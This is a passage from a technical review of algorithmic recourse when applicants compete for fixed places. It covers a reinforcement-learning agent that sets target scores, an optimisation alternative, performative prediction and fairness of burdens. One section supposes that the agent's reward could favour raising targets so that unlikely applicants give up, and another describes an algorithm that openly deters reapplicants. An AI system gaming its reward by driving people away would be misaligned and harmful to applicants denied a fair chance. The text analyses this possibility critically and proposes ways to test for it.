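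For a single round, maximising R is the same as maximising RR^α × RF^τ, so the ranking of outcomes depends only on the ratio of the weights, not on the constants in the formula. At 7 to 5, a 1% rise in reliability raises the reward about as much as a 1.4% rise in feasibility. The absolute size of the weights can still affect training. Haarnoja and colleagues note that scaling up the reward in SAC has the same effect as reducing its bonus for randomness, so larger weights give the agent less reason to explore.

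### Training the target policy

Ceccon and colleagues train both policies with SAC, which suits target scores and feature values because both are continuous. They also cite its sample efficiency, which comes from reusing past experience.

Each training episode for the target policy starts with a new population and lasts 100 rounds. The paper says training took 7,000 time steps, which would be only 70 episodes. Its training curves run over thousands of episodes, so the correct figure is probably 7,000 episodes, or 700,000 simulated rounds.

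A longer validity period slows learning. With β = 0.01 and weights of 7 and 5, the agent's reward began to rise after a few hundred episodes at T = 1 and levelled off after about 2,000. At T = 5, it began to rise after about 1,000 episodes and levelled off after about 3,000, at a total reward of roughly 400.

The agent learns one compromise between reliability and feasibility for each pair of weights. The researchers mapped these compromises by training target policies with different weights, which produced reliability from about 0.20 to 0.95. An institution that changed its priorities would have to train another target policy but could keep the same recommender.

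### Results at 95% reliability

The experiments compare four kinds of system:

- The full method uses the trained target policy and the trained recommender.
- The hybrid uses the trained target policy with an existing recommender, such as Ustun's.
- The last-threshold baseline uses an existing recommender and tells people to reach the most recent threshold.
- The robust baseline, ARR, is an earlier method by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that adds a safety margin to the most recent threshold.

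The last-threshold baseline had a reliability of only about 0.4 with Ustun's or Wachter's method and 0.6 with DiCE. The table shows the feasibility of the other three approaches at a reliability of about 0.95. The hybrid in the table uses Ustun's method.

| Method | T = 1, β = 0.05 | T = 1, β = 0.01 | T = 5, β = 0.05 | T = 5, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
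| Hybrid | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Robust baseline | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

(For the full method at T = 1 and β = 0.01, the paper's text gives a feasibility of 0.365, but both of its current tables give 0.30. The higher number is apparently left over from an earlier version.)

The full method has the highest feasibility in every column. In the easiest setting, it beats the robust baseline by 14 percentage points, of which about 6 seem to come from the learned target and the other 8 from the recommender. At T = 5, most of the advantage comes from the learned target. This split is approximate because the robust baseline may also choose features differently from Ustun's method.

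The recommender improves feasibility less than its low costs would suggest. Its changes cost about a fifth as much as Ustun's, but at T = 1 and β = 0.05 they raised feasibility only from 0.63 to 0.71. With β = 0.01, the trained recommender and Wachter's method paired with the learned target both gave a feasibility of 0.30, so the recommender had no measurable advantage. Ceccon and colleagues suggest that easier recommendations don't lead as directly to completed changes when conditions are hard.

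The reported uncertainties, mostly 0.01 to 0.03, come from ten evaluation episodes. They don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the agent from a different random start, which can matter a lot in reinforcement learning.

When changes are hard to make (β = 0.01 and T = 1), even the best method got only 30% of recently refused applicants to complete the recommended changes and reapply in a given round. To keep reliability high, the agent sets targets high enough that reapplicants who meet them rank ahead of newcomers, and many people can't reach those targets.

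### Does a longer validity period make advice harder?

At β = 0.05, the full method's feasibility fell from 0.71 at T = 1 to 0.45 at T = 5. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent having to recommend more difficult changes so that they stay valid for longer. That is plausible, but the change in how feasibility is calculated would also lower it, even if nothing else changed.

Suppose the bank or university refuses ten people each round. Seven reach their targets and reapply in the next round, two reapply without reaching them, and one gives up for good. At T = 1, feasibility is 7/10, or 0.70. At T = 5, the denominator also includes the four people who gave up in the previous four rounds, because their last applications are still within the five-round window. Feasibility then falls to 7/14, or 0.50, even though applicants behave the same way in both cases.

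The simulated pool also loses about one person per round, so a large part of the drop from 0.71 to 0.45 could come from the measure. This doesn't affect comparisons between methods at the same T, but the figures don't show how much harder durable advice is for applicants. The average target score for each T would have been more informative.

### Targets below the last threshold

A method that adds a safety margin always sets targets above the last threshold, but the trained target policy can also set them below it when it predicts weaker competition. Ceccon and colleagues show this in a short run of the hybrid with T = 1 and β = 0.05, in which reliability stayed at 100%.

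| Round | Threshold | Target for refused applicants | Threshold in the next round | Feasibility in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

In round 2, the agent set a target 0.03 below the threshold that had just applied, and everyone who reached the target got in. The paper says the target was also below the threshold in round 4, though the two are equal to two decimal places.

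In a separate run, the robust baseline also had a reliability of 100%. It always set the target 0.06 above the last threshold, and its targets were on average 0.05 higher than necessary, compared with 0.02 for the agent. Average feasibility was 0.50 for the robust baseline and 0.60 for the agent. These are single runs of eight rounds with different applicants, so they illustrate the mechanism but give only a rough measure of its effect.

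In four of the seven rounds, the agent's target matched the next threshold to two decimal places. The agent's advice partly causes these matches, so they aren't evidence of forecasting skill alone. People who complete a recommendation end up at the target score, and if one of them takes the last available place, the target becomes the threshold. The agent has to estimate how many people will reach the target and how many newcomers will beat it, but it doesn't need to predict a threshold that is independent of its advice.

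The targets also varied little, staying between 0.58 and 0.63. Newcomers in the simulation always come from the same distribution, so a constant target of about 0.6 might work nearly as well once the pool has settled. None of the reported baselines uses a constant target, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from adjusting the target to each round's pool and how much from finding a good average target.

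### The German Credit test

The second version of the simulation, with starting profiles based on German Credit, is harder for the recommender. It has 17 categorical features with 54 categories in total. Moving an applicant from one savings band to the next makes her score jump, so the recommender often can't hit a target exactly. The researchers extended the recommender's training to 20,000 time steps in the first phase and 30,000 in the second.

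| Method | Reliability | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Last-threshold baseline | 0.43 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.06 |
| Hybrid | 0.90 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.05 |
| Full method | 0.89 ± 0.03 | 0.40 ± 0.03 |

These results are for T = 1 and β = 0.05. The learned target more than doubled reliability, as it did with synthetic data, and about halved feasibility. The full method and the hybrid differ by no more than the reported uncertainty, so the test supports the target policy but gives little evidence for the trained recommender.

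Ceccon and colleagues describe the experiment as a preliminary check on whether the method suits real-world settings. It shows that the agent can handle categorical features and correlated starting features, but the applicants' responses to advice are still invented.

### Are the recommendations guaranteed?

The paper's guarantees of validity are observed frequencies. At a reliability of 0.95, one in 20 people who make every recommended change is still refused. If six people make all their recommended changes in a typical round, that is about one such refusal every three rounds. The frequency applies only to the simulated pool the agent was trained on, and could be quite different if real applicants gave up more often or improved more slowly.

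In an appendix, Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that the agent will find the best policy. Haarnoja and colleagues' theorem covers soft policy iteration, the exact procedure from which they derived SAC. The theorem requires a finite number of actions and a table with a separate value for every state and action, but the durable-recourse agent chooses from a continuous range of scores and approximates the values with neural networks. The appendix also lists SAC's entropy bonus as a departure from the theorem's setting, but this seems to be a mistake, since the theorem is about maximising reward and entropy together.

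Theoretical work on SAC has advanced since then, though not far enough to help here. Zorba and Valko (2026), in *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, describe the theory as sparse and prove convergence for a simplified version of SAC. Their policy has a fixed amount of randomness and a mean that is linear in the features of the state. They also assume that estimates of each action's value are always accurate to within a set error. Apart from that and other approximation errors, their bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/5) after N updates, so halving it takes 32 times as many updates. For the version of the update closest to standard SAC, the bound includes an error that doesn't shrink to zero.

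A proof of convergence would show that the agent maximises its reward, but the best policy for that reward may still refuse some applicants who complete the agent's advice. With the weights swapped to 5 and 7, an agent that refuses 60% of these applicants could be closer to the optimum than one that refuses 5%.

### Equal targets and unequal effort

Ceccon and colleagues include the Gini index to promote equity, reasoning that refused applicants should have similar target scores. But two people with the same target may need very different amounts of work to reach it. If the target is 0.60, someone at 0.58 needs one small change, and someone at 0.35 may need several large ones. The index for these two people is zero because it compares only their targets, not their starting scores.

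The experiments in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* illustrate this on census data about income, where a common target required different increases in score from different people. The difference can be larger in reality because the same change is harder for some people than for others. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling all rejected students to retake a standardised test, which is a minor burden for students who can pay for tutoring and several attempts but a serious one for those without the money or time. The durable-recourse agent would not account for this, since it learns one difficulty per feature for the whole population.

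If the Gini index measured equality of effort instead of equality of scores, people who start further behind would get lower targets. But the places would still go to the highest scorers, so the advice they receive would fail more often. An institution that ranks everyone by the same score can't require the same effort from applicants with different starting points and also give them the same chance of success.

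### Learning on real applicants

An untrained agent gives bad advice. In the first phase of training, the recommender ignores how hard each feature is to change, so it might tell an applicant to overhaul the most difficult ones when a small change elsewhere would do. The target policy has to try targets that are too low, which lead to second refusals, and targets that are too high, which make people give up. These mistakes are harmless in a simulation, but each one could set a real applicant back a year or more.

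Ceccon and colleagues call this a key drawback, particularly for the recommender. They suggest training the recommender on existing records of applicants' features, the advice they received and what happened next, but leave that for future work. SAC can learn from stored data, which should make such training easier.

Researchers who run adaptive trials in digital health face a similar problem. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) warns that continued heavy exploration can worsen participants' short-term outcomes when some interventions are more burdensome or risky than others. It recommends using observational records or a pilot study to set the starting policy, and notes that a trial with more participants can explore less with each of them.

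These suggestions seem workable for the recommender. Each applicant who receives advice and reapplies adds a data point about what people can change, and a large lender could collect thousands. But the lender would need to have given varied advice, because records of people told only to reduce their debt provide little evidence of how hard it is to change jobs.

Past records help much less with the target policy. Everyone rejected in a round gets the same target, so each round shows the effect of only one target on the pool, however many people apply. A university with one admission round a year would have 20 such observations after 20 years, while the simulated agent needed thousands of episodes of 100 rounds. If the university had always told people to reach the last threshold, its records wouldn't show how they respond to higher targets. So it would have to train the target policy in a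 simulation and trust that the simulated applicants give up, improve and reapply much as its own do.

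## Anticipating competition without reinforcement learning: population-level targets

A university cannot run thousands of practice admission rounds, but it can use this year's applications to calculate how the ranking would change if people followed its advice. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, September 2026) proposes a method that selects which rejected applicants to advise and what score each should reach, accounting for the new threshold their changes will create. The method optimises these choices on existing data, so no agent has to learn from applicants' responses.

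### Thirty people at 0.60 or twelve at 0.70

Suppose 100 people apply for 20 places. The threshold is 0.60, and the 20 people who get in all score above it. In Jabbari's model everyone then competes again, including those 20. If 30 refused applicants raise their scores to exactly 0.60, none of them gets in, because 20 people still score higher.

Now suppose the university advises only 12 people and sets their target at 0.70. Nine of the 20 accepted people score above 0.70, so 11 places remain for the 12 who reach it. A lottery gives each of the 12 a 92% chance of a place. The other 11 accepted people lose their places.

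Jabbari looks for the policy with the lowest value of

C − λV,

where C is the average cost per refused applicant and V, the validity, is the share of refused applicants who get in after the threshold has moved. Both cover everyone the university refused at first, including people who receive no advice, and C includes effort that doesn't lead to a place. The weight λ sets how much cost one acceptance is worth.

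The table assumes that reaching 0.60 costs each applicant 0.4, that reaching 0.70 costs 0.6, and that λ is 3. These figures are invented.

| Advice | C | V | C − 3V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 people to 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 12 people to 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.1375 | −0.32 |
| 11 people to 0.70 | 0.0825 | 0.1375 | −0.33 |

Advising 30 people to reach the old threshold is worse than giving no advice. Leaving out one of the 12 people saves her the effort and doesn't change how many rejected applicants are accepted. If λ were below 0.6, giving no advice would have the lowest value of the four options.

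Validity is only 14% here, although recourse reliability is at least 92%, because validity is calculated over all 80 refused applicants. With 20 places, it cannot exceed 25%.

### Three kinds of policy

Jabbari compares three kinds of policy:

- A common target tells every refused applicant who can reach a certain score to reach it.
- Personal targets without selection give a separate target, calculated from her features, to everyone who can reach the old threshold.
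- Personal targets with selection also use applicants' features to determine who receives advice.

Each applicant has the same budget B, the most she can spend on changes. An applicant who can't reach the old threshold within B gets no advice. Targets never go below the old threshold. This makes sense in this model, where the threshold cannot fall because nobody leaves and scores only rise.

In principle, personal targets shouldn't be necessary. Everyone faces the same new threshold, so an applicant with a higher target does more work than she needs to, and one with a lower target is rejected despite her work. If the university knew the pool exactly, it could lower every successful applicant's target to the new threshold and stop advising the unsuccessful ones. The same number of refused people would get in, without anyone doing more work. Jabbari didn't test this combination of a common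 target and selection. Personal targets could still help when the next pool differs from the one in the data, because a higher target leaves some margin.

### Calculating how the threshold will move

The method improves a policy by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers the objective. Real acceptance decisions provide little information about that direction, because raising a target slightly usually changes nobody's outcome and occasionally changes someone's abruptly.

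Jabbari therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision during training with a fraction,

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score − t)/τ)),

where t is the threshold and τ determines how gradual the change is. With τ = 0.01, someone 0.01 above the threshold counts as 73% accepted and someone 0.03 above it as 95%. The smoothed threshold is the value of t at which everyone's fractions add up to the number of places. The decision to advise someone is also a fraction during training, and the method rounds it to yes or no at the end.

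No formula gives the smoothed threshold directly, so the program finds it by repeatedly narrowing an interval. To improve the policy, it also needs to know how the threshold would move if it changed a policy parameter θ. The Implicit Function Theorem provides this in three steps:

1. Hold the threshold fixed and calculate how much a small increase in θ would raise the sum of the fractions.
2. Hold θ fixed and calculate how much a small increase in the threshold would lower the sum.
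3. Find the increase in the threshold that cancels the effect of θ, since the sum must still equal the number of places.

In symbols,

dt/dθ = −(Σ ∂a/∂θ) / (Σ ∂a/∂t).

For example, suppose raising θ by 0.01 would add 0.3 acceptances, and raising the threshold by 0.001 would remove 0.5. The threshold then has to rise by 0.0006 to keep the total unchanged, so dt/dθ is 0.06.

The gradient of the objective now includes the chances that applicants lose when others improve. Without this term, the method would treat the threshold as fixed and favour targets just above it, much as a one-shot solver does. The gradient is also quick to compute, even though a policy for the largest dataset has over 1,300 parameters, because they all share the same denominator. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, since it can stop at a local optimum.

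### Common targets cost less

Jabbari tested the method on Adult Income (48,842 people), ACSIncome (195,665 Californians), German Credit (1,000), GiveMeSomeCredit (150,000) and two synthetic populations of 6,000 each. Each dataset had two decision models, one with a linear score and one with a quadratic score, which were then converted to probabilities. By default, 40% of people got places and the budget was 0.75.

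Cost was the straight-line distance between profiles, with numerical features measured in standard deviations. The budget therefore let someone change a single numerical feature by three quarters of a standard deviation. The optimisation treated categories as continuous, so an applicant could in effect move partway from one occupation to another. Real applicants can't do this, so the costs are best used to compare policies.

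Common targets offered good trade-offs at low to medium validity, while personal targets reached the highest validity at a higher cost. At λ = 3, the personal policy with selection set a higher target than the common policy for 80% to 100% of the people whom both advised, depending on the dataset and decision model. The average cost for these people was 0.695 to 0.745 under the personal policy and 0.507 to 0.576 under the common policy.

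Many people's personal targets were thus nearly as far away as their budget allowed. If everyone reaches such a target, as many rejected applicants are accepted as the budget permits, whatever the threshold turns out to be. That probably explains the high validity and the high cost. Personal targets also had the lowest objective values in training, yet some of them cost more and achieved less than common targets on new data, which Jabbari suggests may be due to overfitting.

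The difference was clearer at larger budgets. On ACSIncome with the quadratic model and λ = 10, raising the budget from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the personal policy's validity from 9.6% to 51.4% and its average cost from 0.05 to 1.11. At a budget of 1.5, the common target achieved about the same validity at a cost of 0.61.

Selecting which applicants received targets was more clearly useful. In one synthetic population with λ = 3, Jabbari kept the personal targets but gave them to every eligible applicant. Validity rose only from 13.9% to 14.4%, while average cost rose from 0.148 to 0.223. The cost of changes that didn't lead to a place more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.121 per refused applicant.

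Accepting more people also raised validity, though mainly by raising its upper limit. In the same population with λ = 30, increasing the share of people accepted from 20% to 60% raised validity from 7.1% to 26.3%. The highest possible validity rose from 25% to 100%, so the policy achieved a little over a quarter of the maximum in both cases.

### One round without trial and error

Ceccon and colleagues train their agent in a simulation of many rounds, whereas Jabbari's method makes 500 adjustments on data the university already has, and nobody receives bad advice while it trains. But it needs a cost function and a decision model simple enough to compute each person's lowest-cost response.

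The calculation also assumes that everyone who receives advice follows it in full, nobody gives up, and no newcomers arrive. It covers only one change and one new decision, so it ignores how this year's advice will affect competition in later years. The durable-recourse agent's simulation accounts for all of these factors, but mostly with guessed formulas.

Jabbari tested what happens when some people ignore the advice. On German Credit with λ = 30, validity was 31.2% and average cost was 0.493 when everyone complied. When each person had a 50% chance of complying, average cost halved to 0.246, but validity fell by only about a third, to 20.9%, because those who acted had fewer competitors. The policy still used the targets for full compliance, so a university that expected half of its applicants to act could probably set lower ones.

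Nobody has compared the two methods under the same conditions, and Jabbari notes that their different assumptions make this difficult. For a university with one admission round a year, the calculation seems the more practical starting point. The university could compare the predicted threshold with the actual one each year and correct its assumptions.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) avoids the moving threshold by matching each applicant to a provider that has room for her. Suppose two applicants want loans, and two banks can make one loan each. Either applicant could qualify at the first bank in one month. At the second bank, one would need two months and the other five. Advising them separately would send both to the first bank, which would have to reject one. A central planner would send the applicant who needs only two months to the second bank, and both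 would get loans.

The planner converts each cost c into a weight e^(−γc), where γ sets how much differences in cost matter. It then finds the matching with the highest total weight that stays within each lender's capacity. Khotanlou and colleagues also calculate how to redistribute places between lenders. The approach works only if competing lenders accept a shared planner and reserve places for the people it assigns to them.

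### A target can be stable and still be bad

The trouble with the old threshold is an example of a wider problem. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts she is likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

They distinguish two properties that a model can have:

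- A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- A performatively optimal model gives the best result of any model when each is judged on the data it produces itself.

The 100-applicant example shows how much these can differ. Suppose the lowest of the 20 accepted scores is 0.61, each year's pool starts out with the same scores, and the university always recommends the last threshold it saw. After a year of recommending 0.60, it sees a threshold of 0.61 and recommends that. If 28 refused people reach 0.61, they tie with the accepted person at that score, and the 29 of them compete for one place. The threshold is still 0.61, so the university recommends 0.61 again.

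A target of 0.70 is also stable, in that it matches the threshold it creates, but 11 of the 12 people who reach it get in. Recommending the latest threshold leads to 0.61 and stays there. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a paper on this problem, includes a case in which methods that seek stable models converge to the worst possible one.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model close to the optimal one if the population responds weakly and smoothly and the loss function is well behaved. Competition for fixed places easily breaks these conditions, because a tiny change in a target can alter many outcomes at once. Jabbari's method doesn't rely on them. It evaluates each policy at the threshold that policy would create and searches for the best policy rather than just a stable one, but it isn't guaranteed to find it.

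Sometimes no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes a case in which the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than one half and 1 otherwise. A model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the models produced by a suitable learning algorithm gives a stable mixture, however the population responds. A university using this method would choose each year's target at random, and applicants might reasonably resent that.

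### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022; published at ICML 2023) extends these ideas to agents that make sequences of decisions. (Radanovic also helped design the durable-recourse agent.) In this framework, the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the agent's policy. A stable policy is the best response to the environment it creates, while an optimal policy earns the most reward once the environment has reacted to it.

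In their example, an agent chooses between actions a and b. If it chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − εθ for a and 0.5 + εθ for b. With ε = 0.2, always choosing b gives a reward of 0.5 and is stable. Setting θ = 0.25 lowers the reward for a to 0.45 but raises the reward for b to 0.55, for an average of 0.525. An agent that treats these rewards as fixed would then stop choosing a, since b has the higher reward, and its average reward would return to 0.5.

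Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly and the objective penalizes concentrating on a few states and actions strongly enough. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of only 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 200,000, even though rewards of up to 1 per step would total at most 10 after discounting. Retraining may work with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

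Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) covers populations that take several rounds to adjust, which would include applicants who need a year to improve. It also reuses data from earlier rounds, so it needs less data per round. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that random mixtures of policies can always reach local stability, where no small adjustment would help in the environments they create, but not always global stability, where no other policy would do better in those environments.

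*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm guaranteed to get close to the optimal policy. The algorithm tries slightly different versions of a policy, compares their results after the environment has reacted, and moves towards the better ones. The guarantee again requires smooth responses and a strong enough penalty term. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many trials, so a university could run the algorithm only in a simulation.

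Accounting for how the population responds to decisions can make a large difference. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates a loan market in which past approvals encourage more people from the same group to apply. When profit was the only aim, an agent whose gradient included this response earned 7.5 million, compared with 1.1 million for a standard agent that ended up approving almost everyone. These agents decide who gets a loan and give no advice, so the size of the gain may not carry over to recourse.

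The durable-recourse agent already accounts for much of the applicant pool's response to its advice, because training tests each policy on the simulated pool that the policy produces. But real applicants may also react to the policy's reputation, for instance by ignoring advice once they hear that it often fails. If a university kept retraining an agent on past records, the agent might miss such reactions and settle on a stable policy that serves applicants badly.

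## Who gains and who gives up when places are fixed

The durable-recourse agent can change who gets a place, how much work applicants do beforehand, and who gives up, but it can't change how many people get in because the number of places is fixed. Its reward captures only part of these effects.

### Nine places for ten newcomers

The simulation by Ceccon and colleagues has ten newcomers and nine places per round, so at most nine in ten entrants can get in over the long run. At the end of a 100-round episode, 110 of the 1,010 entrants either have given up or are still in the system.

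Success rates among refused applicants can hide this limit. The table compares two invented policies in a pool that has settled, so one person gives up each round.

| People per round | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers accepted at once | 7 | 4 |
| Newcomers refused | 3 | 6 |
| Refused applicants who later get in | 2 | 5 |
| Refused applicants who give up | 1 | 1 |
| Share of refused applicants who eventually get in | 67% | 83% |

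Nine in ten entrants get in under both policies, although policy B looks better for refused applicants. Policy B's advice puts more reapplicants ahead of newcomers, who then need advice themselves. Under policy B, five people per round have to improve and reapply to get a place, compared with two under policy A.

The agent's reward covers only people who have already been rejected. If a newcomer loses a place to a reapplicant, the agent's reward does not fall in that round, and the newcomer joins the people it advises in the next round. Segal and colleagues acknowledge that their college admissions model also leaves out the interests of new candidates, and suggest that recourse may therefore need further fairness criteria.

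The extra work under policy B may still be worthwhile if it makes people better students or borrowers, but it doesn't create places. More people can get in only if institutions add places or move them to where applicants can use them. In experiments with several providers, Khotanlou and colleagues found that small changes in capacity brought total welfare close to its upper limit.

### What the learned target changed on German Credit

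Ceccon and colleagues don't report how many refused applicants succeeded in the German Credit test, but multiplying average reliability by average feasibility gives an estimate. The table does this for 100 recently refused people in a given round.

| Outcome | Last-threshold baseline | Hybrid | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the changes, reapply and get in | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Complete the changes, reapply and are refused | 44 | 4 | 4 |
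| Do not complete the changes and reapply | 22 | 64 | 60 |

The full method's learned target hardly changes the number of people who succeed by following the advice. The difference between 34 and 36 is well within the reported uncertainty. Its main effect is that far fewer people do everything the advice asks and are still refused, but the share who don't complete the changes and reapply rises from 22% to 60%.

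Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to those 60 people. The validity period in this test was one round, so everyone who hadn't given up reapplied in the next. The last row therefore combines people who gave up with people who reapplied after making only some of the changes. Some of those who reapplied may have got places with scores below the target. Others may have followed the advice and put a lot of effort into changes that failed.

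These figures are approximate because the product of two averages can differ from the average of the products. Suppose reliability is 1 and feasibility is 0.3 in one round, then 0.5 and 0.9 in the next. Multiplying the averages gives 0.75 × 0.6 = 45%, but the average share who succeed is (30% + 45%)/2 = 37.5%.

The percentages may also refer to pools of different sizes. A pool of stable size has about 20 refusals per round if 5% of refused applicants give up each time, and about ten if 10% do. A 34% success rate in the larger pool is about seven people per round, and 36% in the smaller one is fewer than four. The learned policy could therefore have a slightly higher success rate and still get fewer refused applicants in, with the remaining places going to newcomers or to people who fell short of their targets.

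### When the reward favours quitting

Feasibility is meant to penalise discouraging advice, but an applicant who quits lowers it for at most T rounds and is then no longer counted. Applicants who keep reapplying without completing the recommended changes are counted again after every refusal.

Suppose there are ten recently refused applicants in each round, four of them complete the changes, and one of the others never will. The validity period is one round. If she stays, feasibility is 4/10 in every round. If she quits, it is 4/10 in the next round and 4/9 after that, provided nothing else changes. With a weight of 5 on feasibility, her absence increases the agent's reward by

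5 × 0.9 × ln(10/9) ≈ 0.47

in each later round in which she would otherwise have counted.

The calculation is different for someone who would eventually reach her target. Her success would raise feasibility, but she would also compete for a place with others who had followed the advice. If there were too few places for all of them, her departure would raise reliability. The penalty for losing her ends after T rounds, but her departure permanently reduces competition.

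The agent can push people out by raising the target, but everyone refused in that round gets the same target, so the others would also find it harder to reach. If a higher target reduced completions from four to three in one round, the agent would lose 5 × 0.9 × ln(4/3) ≈ 1.29 points, and would need about three rounds of the 0.47-point gain to recover them. Raising the target would therefore gain points overall only if it pushed out people who rarely complete the changes without stopping many others from completing them.

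The reward makes this strategy possible, but no one has observed it. Ceccon and colleagues describe a short run in which the agent sometimes set its target below the last threshold, which doesn't suggest a strategy of driving people away. But they don't report how many people dropped out under any method, so their results can't rule it out.

Segal and colleagues' algorithm openly uses deterrence. It calculates the target score at which each refused applicant would stop trying, and uses these scores to limit how many reapply. In their college example, the best refused applicant has a score of 0.5. If only she reapplied, a score of 0.71 would be enough to outrank the second-best newcomer. To make sure nobody else reapplies, the college has to set the target at 0.9, where the next applicant no longer finds the effort worthwhile. The best refused applicant needs 0.38 more units of effort to gain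 the extra 0.19, which serves only to keep someone else from reapplying. Segal and colleagues want further criteria for recourse, partly to prevent decision makers from misusing recourse.

### Counting exits and effort

Researchers could test for this by counting exits, but the count alone would be hard to interpret. Exits and people still in the system always add up to 110 at the end of an episode, so a policy with few exits may simply have more people who keep reapplying with little chance of success. It would help to report both numbers, along with how often people had applied before giving up, how far they were from their targets, and whether they had carried out earlier advice.

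Another useful measure is total effort per acceptance, including failed changes and the effort of people who never get in. Every policy fills 900 places per episode, so any difference between policies would come from how much work the advice causes. A lower figure isn't necessarily better if the work also improves people's abilities.

A more direct test would retrain the target policy in a simulation where targets don't affect dropout, with the average dropout rate held constant. If the agent then chose lower targets, the higher ones had probably increased its reward partly by discouraging applicants.

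One possible remedy is to keep counting people who quit in the feasibility measure until the episode ends. The agent would then no longer benefit from waiting for them to drop out of the measure, but it could have a reason to keep people applying when they have little chance of success. The reliability term would only partly limit this, because it ignores applicants who never complete the recommended changes.

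### When equal targets burden one group more

Ceccon and colleagues treat similar target scores as a form of equity. Equal targets place similar burdens on groups if the groups start with similar scores, find the same changes equally hard and are equally likely to be refused. A group that is worse off in any of these ways will usually bear a greater burden.

In the durable-recourse simulation, dropout rises with the score gap, so a common target will also drive out more members of a group that is usually further behind. Their departure is also the most likely to benefit the agent, since they are less likely to reach the target.

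Barrainkua and colleagues point out that even equal average costs for refused people can hide a disparity. They multiply the average cost for a group's refused members by the share of the group that is refused:

burden per member = average cost if refused × (1 − acceptance rate).

Suppose recourse takes rejected applicants an average of four months in both groups. If 20% of the first group and 60% of the second are rejected, the average burden per member is 0.8 months in the first group and 2.4 months in the second.

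They also measure the burden on qualified people whom the model wrongly rejects, and who must do extra work to make up for its mistake. Their training method, MISOB, reduced this burden for all groups on real datasets without lowering overall accuracy, and it doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. When places are fixed, though, accepting someone the model had wrongly rejected means rejecting someone else.

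An institution can also create a disparity by choosing whom to advise. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* reports results by gender for the policy that sets personal targets and selects who receives them. On the Adult Income dataset, the policy advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, where "eligible" means refused but able to reach the original threshold within the budget. Compared with no advice, it raised the share of refused men who got in by about 23 percentage points and the share of refused women by 11.

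Women's average cost was 0.161, compared with 0.276 for men, but this average includes people who received no advice, so the lower figure partly reflects women being left out. It doesn't mean their changes were easier. SafeAR's test on the same dataset found higher costs for women.

Making the decision model's predictions fairer doesn't reliably make recourse fairer. In *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, Cavus and Yardimci (2026) examined 3,357 counterfactuals across five datasets and found that reweighting training examples to make predictions fairer tended to increase the disparity in recourse. Resampling people near the decision boundary gave a better balance, but it could overcorrect. On Adult Income with a logistic regression model, it raised women's acceptance rate from 32% of men's to 112%, and among people who actually had high incomes, women became 1.77 times as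 likely as men to be accepted.

The recourse search method mattered more than the type of decision model. A method that copies the nearest accepted person placed larger burdens on disadvantaged groups, perhaps because they have fewer accepted members to copy. An evolutionary search that can construct new profiles produced almost no gap between groups in distance or number of changes. The German Credit evidence is thin because its test set had only 14 refused people from one group and 22 from the other. The audit also used a fixed cut-off, so it can't show how these differences develop when people compete for places.

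### Twenty rounds with unequal starting points

Bell and colleagues studied that question by adding two groups to the earlier simulation of competing applicants. In their motivating example, two students, Anne and Dawn, apply to a gifted programme. Anne narrowly misses the cut-off, and Dawn is far below it because of her circumstances. Both improve a great deal, but Anne gets in on her next attempt while Dawn is still refused after reapplying three times.

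Bell and colleagues assess this using substantive equality of opportunity, which holds that a fair competition must account for the circumstances in which people built their qualifications. They follow the economist John Roemer, who proposed comparing people only with others from similar circumstances. On this view, Dawn's progress should count for more than comparing her score with Anne's suggests.

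The simulation starts with 1,000 applicants. Each round has 100 places, and 100 newcomers join after the first round, half from each group. An applicant's score is the average of two features. Both groups include high performers with similar scores, but the weaker applicants in the disadvantaged group start zero to three standard deviations lower. Bell and colleagues ran each setting for 20 rounds with 100 random seeds.

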